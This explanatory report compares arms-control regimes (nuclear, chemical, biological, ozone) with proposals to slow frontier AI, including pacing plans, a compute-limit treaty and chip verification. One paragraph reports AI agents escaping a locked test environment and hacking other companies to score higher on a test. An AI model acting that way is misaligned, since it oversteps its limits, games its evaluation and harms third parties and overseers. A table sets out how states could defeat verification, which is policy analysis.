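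Accounting also misses anything a government does not declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take dust samples. Countries can refuse to sign it. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken any of these rules, it can refer the country to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions.

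The inspections cover only a small part of the world's bomb material. Figures from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, add up to 1,805 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Inspectors monitor 170 tonnes of it, or 9%. Most of the rest belongs to countries with nuclear weapons, which do not have to let inspectors see it.

### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine today: the five the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, the three that never joined it, and North Korea.

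This difference is relevant to Max More's claim that the spread of the bomb shows that controls are futile, but it does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Countries that started and then stopped are better evidence. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina and Libya all gave up work that could have led to a bomb, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

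Several members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cheated. In 1992, inspectors took samples in North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but a decade of threats and bargaining did not stop the programme. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and now has around 60 warheads. Intelligence agencies rather than inspectors caught Libya, which had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan was a Pakistani engineer who had taken the designs from an employer in the Netherlands in the 1970s. In 2003, the American and British governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya intercepted, and Libya gave up its programme that December.

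After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, exporting countries tightened their rules and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group now has 48 members, including Russia and China. Since 1992, they have generally sold reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at American urging, they made an exception for India. This gave India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, access to much of the trade that other countries had gained by agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons.

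### The nuclear agreements in 2026

Inspectors have largely lost sight of Iran's programme. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That contained

440 × 0.6 = 264 kilograms of uranium-235

or enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of that enrichment was already done. Natural uranium has about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60% has fewer than one.

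Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported that Iran had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites or said what happened to the uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The attackers wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but SIPRI argues that they undermined this aim by ending continuous monitoring. The bombs destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, which may well have delayed Iran, but outsiders now know much less about how far it is from a weapon.

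The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's five-yearly review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. Members adopt its final document by consensus, so any of the 191 can block it. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of objecting, there would be a 62% chance of at least one objection. In practice, the objectors have been governments with a particular interest at stake. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and that Russia did so in 2022 over the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies. In 2026, the United States insisted on criticising Iran, which Iran refused to accept.

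The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference president had already removed calls for a no-first-use policy and for a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Leaving those disputes out might produce a document, but the members' legal duties do not depend on one. The treaty is in more danger if members stop believing that the others will keep their side of the bargain than if a conference ends without a document.

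New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) explains that the treaty also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, until the Covid-19 pandemic halted them in 2020. They never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile.

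New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that six days later the Russian foreign minister said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. The American government wants a new agreement that includes China and also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has long held that the United States and Russia must cut their larger arsenals first. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States has 3,700 and Russia 4,400 in their usable stockpiles.

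On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set out no steps towards limits. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping's published remarks left out China's usual precondition. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that China could accept the old limit of 700 missiles and bombers because it is unlikely to have that many. It also warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

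### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Under the treaty, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that suits that use. This makes a new nerve agent illegal even before anyone adds it to a list.

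The lists, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors visit:

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | No more than one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Limited | Members declare amounts above 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
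| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale industry | Members declare production above 30 tonnes a year, with inspections above 200 tonnes |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. A member that suspects another can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No member has demanded one. Governments may fear that a fruitless search would embarrass them, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

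Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Inspectors watched the destruction, so there is good evidence that the declared weapons no longer exist.

Undeclared weapons are harder to find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts. By 2016, the OPCW thought it had overseen the end of the Syrian programme. SIPRI reports that later investigations proved the government had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body that was identifying who had ordered the attacks. Inspectors had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration for years but could not resolve them while Bashar al-Assad was in power. After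 he fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August 2026.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, according to the British government, Russian agents used the nerve agent Novichok against a former spy in England. In 2025, the OPCW confirmed that a riot control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine. Police may use such chemicals, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Some governments have also accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons. These violations are serious, but far smaller than the attacks that 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents would have made possible.

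### Biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They may do research on vaccines and defences, so a laboratory may be allowed to keep a strain of anthrax for that research but not for use in a weapon. The convention requires no declarations. Since 1987, members have promised to submit yearly reports, but many do not.

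A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the only formal complaint, in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

Joy took the American decision that preceded this convention as a model. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, secretly expanded its own programme soon after signing. Tens of thousands of people in the programme worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and its Biopreparat organisation looked like a civilian drug enterprise. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected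 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspicious sites. The US government rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching countries that cheated.

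The first objection has some merit because germs multiply. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can become about a trillion in 20 hours (2^40), so a violator could destroy a stock before an inspection and grow it back afterwards. Inspectors therefore cannot track germs the way they track plutonium. However, a programme as large as the Soviet one also needs fermenters, test sites and thousands of staff, which are much harder to hide. The protocol would probably have been more useful against governments than against small groups.

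The convention still has no inspectors. Its support unit has grown from three people in 2006 to four, while the OPCW employs about 500. According to SIPRI, a working group on strengthening the convention began drafting concrete text in 2025, but procedural disputes kept it from adopting a final report. The United States also invited other countries to join an American-led project that would use AI to monitor compliance. Software could search papers, purchases and satellite images for warning signs, but someone would still need permission to enter a suspected laboratory.

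### Supplier clubs

Three other groups of exporting countries resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group formed in 1985, after Iraq made chemical weapons with Western materials. Its members coordinate export licences for ingredients and equipment used to make chemical and biological weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 mainly restricts missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some electronics.

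These groups have no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Members agree on lists of goods to control, and each government makes its own decisions on export licences. The groups can slow a weapons programme that needs foreign parts. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned a joint missile project around 1990, while it was under pressure from suppliers and the US government. But North Korea, which was not in the missile group, sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China belongs to the nuclear group but not to the other three.

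Consensus decision-making has become a particular problem for the Wassenaar Arrangement because Russia is a member. SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the control list, so a growing number of countries and the EU adopted the proposed controls on their own. An export-control group can still be useful when its members cannot agree, because its technical discussions give governments a common list to copy, but countries that do not copy it may still sell the goods.

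### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave countries a stronger reason to join. It limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members could not trade these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later could not import certain products containing them from those countries.

Suppose that staying out saves a country €20 million a year, and its trade in the restricted goods with the rest of the world is worth €50 million to it. If members account for a share k of that trade, the country gains by joining once

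50 × k > 20

or when members account for more than 40%.

Besides limiting trade, the Montreal Protocol encouraged poorer countries to join by giving them extra time to comply and, from 1991, money from a common fund. A few large companies made much of the world's supply of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. By 2009, every UN member had joined the treaty.

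Air measurements can also reveal violations without an inspector first having to find a hidden factory, as they did with one banned CFC. In 2018, scientists reported that its emissions had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars members from selling Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to countries that have not joined. This gives a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join. The Biological Weapons Convention offers no such advantage, because a country outside it can still buy the same laboratory equipment as members.

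### Five features compared

The differences between these regimes partly reflect what they try to control. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements:

| Field | Scarce physical input | Detectability | Separable from civilian use | Capable actors | Commercial value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Fairly high | Partly | Dozens of countries | Low |
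| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients | Medium | Partly | Many countries, a few groups | Low |
| Biological weapons | No | Low | Hardly | Many countries, perhaps small groups | Low for weapons, high for the shared tools |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No | High, from air samples | Not needed, given substitutes | Few large producers | Medium |
| Frontier AI | Yes, advanced chips | High for sites, low for purpose | Hardly | Few | Very high |
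| Ageing treatments | No | High for trials and sales, low for laboratory work | Hardly | Many | High |
| Nanomaterials | No | Low without laboratory tests | Substance by substance | Many | High overall, often low for one substance |

Frontier AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a scarce input. Few companies can make the chips it needs, just as few countries enrich uranium. But a bomb will always need several kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. Chip controls also do little to stop people from copying models that already exist.

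Large AI data centres are easy to find. One with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its buildings are visible from space. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need some way to check. Enrichment plants pose a similar problem, because they look much the same whether they make reactor fuel or bomb material. Nuclear inspectors can measure the enrichment of a sample, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

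That is also why harmful uses of AI are hard to separate from legitimate ones. Reactor fuel is usually below 5% uranium-235 and bomb material about 90%, so there is a wide gap in which to set a limit. The same AI model can find software flaws for a defender or an attacker. A limit on training compute is only a rough substitute for an enrichment limit.

Only a few companies, mainly in the United States and China, can train frontier models, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate than one among 191 countries. The models' commercial value makes it harder, because a limit on frontier training would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. By contrast, most countries that gave up nuclear weapons could keep their nuclear power stations, and chemical companies lost very little when governments banned nerve gas.

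Ageing treatments have almost none of the features that helped the weapons treaties. Many universities can do the research, which needs no rare material, and only large trials and sales are hard to hide. A drug that worked would also be very valuable. Governments would have no agreed reason for inspections, because most would welcome longer healthy lives. National rules can already protect patients who do not travel abroad for treatment.

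For nanomaterials, the ozone treaty is a closer comparison than the weapons treaties. Many factories can make nanomaterials from common materials, and inspectors need an electron microscope to find them in a product. Banning the whole category would be very costly, but a government can restrict one substance in one use, as the EU did with titanium dioxide in food, and manufacturers can often replace it. A worldwide agreement would be most useful for a particle that spread across borders through air or water, as CFCs do.

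### Treaties and great-power interests

Sceptics may object that the weapons treaties succeeded only where the great powers already wanted them to. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon nuclear weapons programmes. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their nuclear weapons, which they valued most.

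The countries most likely to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may be those that had little interest in nuclear weapons anyway. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this in a 2016 study and still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nobody can measure a government's motives exactly, so some of the treaty's apparent effect may still be due to members' existing lack of interest.

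Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed them in front of inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention gives inspectors no right to enter laboratories, and Russia's military biological laboratories have remained closed to outsiders. The contrast suggests that inspection rights matter, though Russia also had an interest in destroying its chemical stockpile, which was old and dangerous to keep, and other governments helped pay for the destruction.

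Smaller countries can also make treaties without the great powers. The convention against anti-personnel mines took effect in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China, and most countries joined. But five European members announced in 2025 that they would leave because of the danger from Russia.

Great-power interest thus often determines whether governments make a treaty and whether anyone punishes a violator. Governments that share an interest in a treaty still need a way to check what the others are doing. Russia and the United States may both want to stay within New START's old limits, but without inspections, each has to plan for the possibility that the other has loaded extra warheads onto its missiles.

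## Proposals for an agreed slowdown of AI

A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among several developers or states to advance AI more slowly than each could alone. People who want AI to advance more slowly disagree about whether the slowdown would have to cover the companies of one country, the United States and China, or the whole world. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but the rest of the world was free to continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

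The six-month estimate assumes that a pause gains no more time than the follower's lag. A pause would gain more if Chinese developers depend on American work as heavily as they do in Gan's model. The two-year estimate is rougher, because no developer outside the United States and China has yet had a chance to take the lead.

### What AI companies and their employees proposed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its own training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt.

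A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories, and the blogger Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories in total. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI took the same position in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

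In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down now. Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not act on their own or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. With current models, Amodei argued, researchers could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the danger. Under Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Governments would help companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, since competition law may forbid such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

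According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei suggested four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. He considered the full pause unlikely and wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" in the meantime, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon endorsed the plan, though none named a rate of progress they would accept.

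On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and broader pacing of the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would require a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait.

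Suppose that developing each generation of models takes T days once the previous one can help, and that no useful work happens during a wait of W days. Then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (T + W)

If a generation takes 180 days to develop, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations per year from 2.0 to 1.5. If AI shortens the work to 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from 12 to 4. A 60-day wait would limit companies to about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four, however fast the work became. The rule would therefore matter most if AI research sped up dramatically, which is the case Amodei fears. In practice it would slow companies less than this, because their staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

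Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, except for safety work. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's blog post, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could check the new one. It also gave a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it had postponed training by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs better evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide it if they have enough access and independence. Amodei offers bank examiners as a precedent, but they work for the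 regulator, whereas the AI companies invite their own evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### A treaty to halt the most advanced training

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely, which might take decades. They think nobody knows how to control such an AI and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. The treaty would let people keep using existing models.

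The treaty would set two limits on the compute used in training:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and developers passed it years ago. Training the original GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect negotiators to adjust it.

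Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would reach the lower limit in

10^22 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 million seconds

or about 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach the upper one. A cheater would therefore have to combine many small groups of chips to carry out prohibited training in a reasonable time.

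Compute limits alone would not work for long. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, developers could match Kimi K2.5 about 20 months after its release without exceeding the upper limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. This is probably its most difficult provision, because American courts rarely let the government suppress a publication and research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips are.

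The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council that other powerful states could join later. A small council could change the rules quickly, without the vetoes that have stalled the nuclear treaty's review conferences. Governments that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project directly. That would be extremely risky against a country with nuclear weapons, and it could end inspections, as it did in Iran.

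### How inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart studied how governments could detect cheating by a well-resourced state in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors would first locate the AI chips. They recommend tracking chips from the few factories that make them rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

A small error in counting the world's AI chips could leave enough unaccounted for to train a large model. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If inspectors located 99.9% of them, the missing 20,000 could be used to repeat GPT-4's training in about a month. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China alone is 33 times that number.

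New chips could help inspectors by reporting their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to prove that no other device had sent it. But a cheater who extracted the key could use it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

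Governments would also have to declare their data centres. Inspectors could visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology. Very few data centres would be small enough for inspectors to skip. A single site with 5,000 H100 chips could reach the treaty's upper limit in about six days, and several smaller sites can train one model together by exchanging results over a network.

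The next task is to find out what the declared chips are computing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to see whether the results match. They would then calculate

unexplained chip-hours = all available chip-hours − chip-hours verified

A run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, whether it uses one chip or many. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. At a centre with 100,000 chips, the share rises to more than 99%. The rerunning would also have to take place on computers that both governments trusted not to leak the code, and no such facility exists.

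Limiting the connections between chips might be simpler. Inspectors could let chips exchange data freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. Each group could still serve customers but could not exchange results fast enough to join a large training run efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips.

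Some of the most useful evidence could come from inspectors' interviews with engineers and from whistleblowers, whom governments could protect and reward. Whistleblowers might reveal forbidden research that could not be detected by counting chips. But insiders may take many years to come forward, as they did in the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues would therefore also rely on intelligence agencies, which can compare satellite images, electricity use and purchases of chips with what a government has declared.

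| Method | Readiness | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Available now, with access | Hide chips that it never declared |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | Extract a chip's secret key |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Train in the unchecked hours |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | Needs minor hardware changes | Invent training methods that exchange less data |
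| Monitoring processors | Perhaps two years of work | Tamper with the processor |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Intimidate staff or use a very small team |
| Intelligence | Available now | Hide the work among many ordinary data centres |

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because physical access can often replace technology that is not ready, but they acknowledge that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. More efficient training would make every method in the table less effective, since a cheater would need fewer chips, less electricity and fewer staff. Governments therefore have a reason to start on verification before they agree on a limit, as the employees asked in their letter.

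### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, but not to limit its development. At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to define the risks that would make them hold back a model. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but that they have no common standard. The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025. A fourth summit met in New Delhi a year later.

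On 29 September 2026, American companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) According to Reuters, six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord covers how companies supervise their work, not how fast they develop AI.

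On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

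The United States and China have made more specific promises to each other. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. President Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

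Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would begin a regular dialogue by November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly by mid-November who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

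The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Chinese state media described Xi's position in more general terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

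It is unclear how far either president would go. Trump said both leaders wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but on the same trip he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". In 2025, Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* described China's proposal for a world organisation to set rules for AI, at a time when the United States opposed AI regulation by international bodies. Yet a Global Times article quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attacked Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. This reaction is not surprising, since the plan would tighten chip controls on China while asking it to cooperate.

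### Would rivals cheat?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would continue in secret while the United States kept its word. China could raise the same objection about the United States. Aditya Sinha argues in the New Indian Express that this problem is worst for a speed limit. The 1963 nuclear test ban allowed underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them, and later treaties limited missile launchers that satellites could count. Nobody can measure from outside how fast AI is improving itself. A limit on chips or training runs is therefore easier to enforce than Amodei's waiting period, at least between countries that do not admit each other's evaluators.

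Sinha also describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of an AI race between two countries. Depending on the assumptions, both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei fears this last outcome and wants to prevent it with chip controls. In the model, however, the follower stops sprinting only when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought. That is a reason to share evidence about dangerous incidents, though a government may distrust alarming evidence from its rival.

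Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who question the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, also doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else. If they are right, a country would lose less from another's cheating than advocates of racing assume, so it could accept imperfect verification. The argument is weaker if AI soon begins to improve itself very quickly, because even brief undetected cheating might then produce a large lead. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions in either case. He also points out that the risk of an authoritarian state winning the race is a reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to reject a pause that includes China.

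### What delay would cost

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a slowdown. Max More made a similar argument about ageing research in 2000. A slowdown would also postpone economic growth.

A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Suppose that more advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, a one-year delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

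20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times. With a risk that high, a short delay is easy to justify if researchers use the time well. A 30-year halt is harder to justify for people alive today, since it would have to lower that chance by more than 7.5 percentage points, which is most of the risk at the lower end of Hinton's range. Counting future generations would favour a longer halt, as would counting the medical discoveries that researchers could still make with existing models.

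### Who would gain power

Critics also distrust the companies that ask for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He also thought Amodei had ignored the danger of giving officials the power to stop AI development. In August, according to Sinha, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI persuaded President Trump to stop a proposed industry self-regulator because it would entrench the top three laboratories.

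This objection is stronger against Amodei's plan than against the treaty. If every company has to wait 90 days, the leader stays ahead. Under a halt, the leading companies would lose much of the value of their lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological advantage. But Amodei also wants companies to remain legally liable for harm even when they follow the rules, so the law would protect them less.

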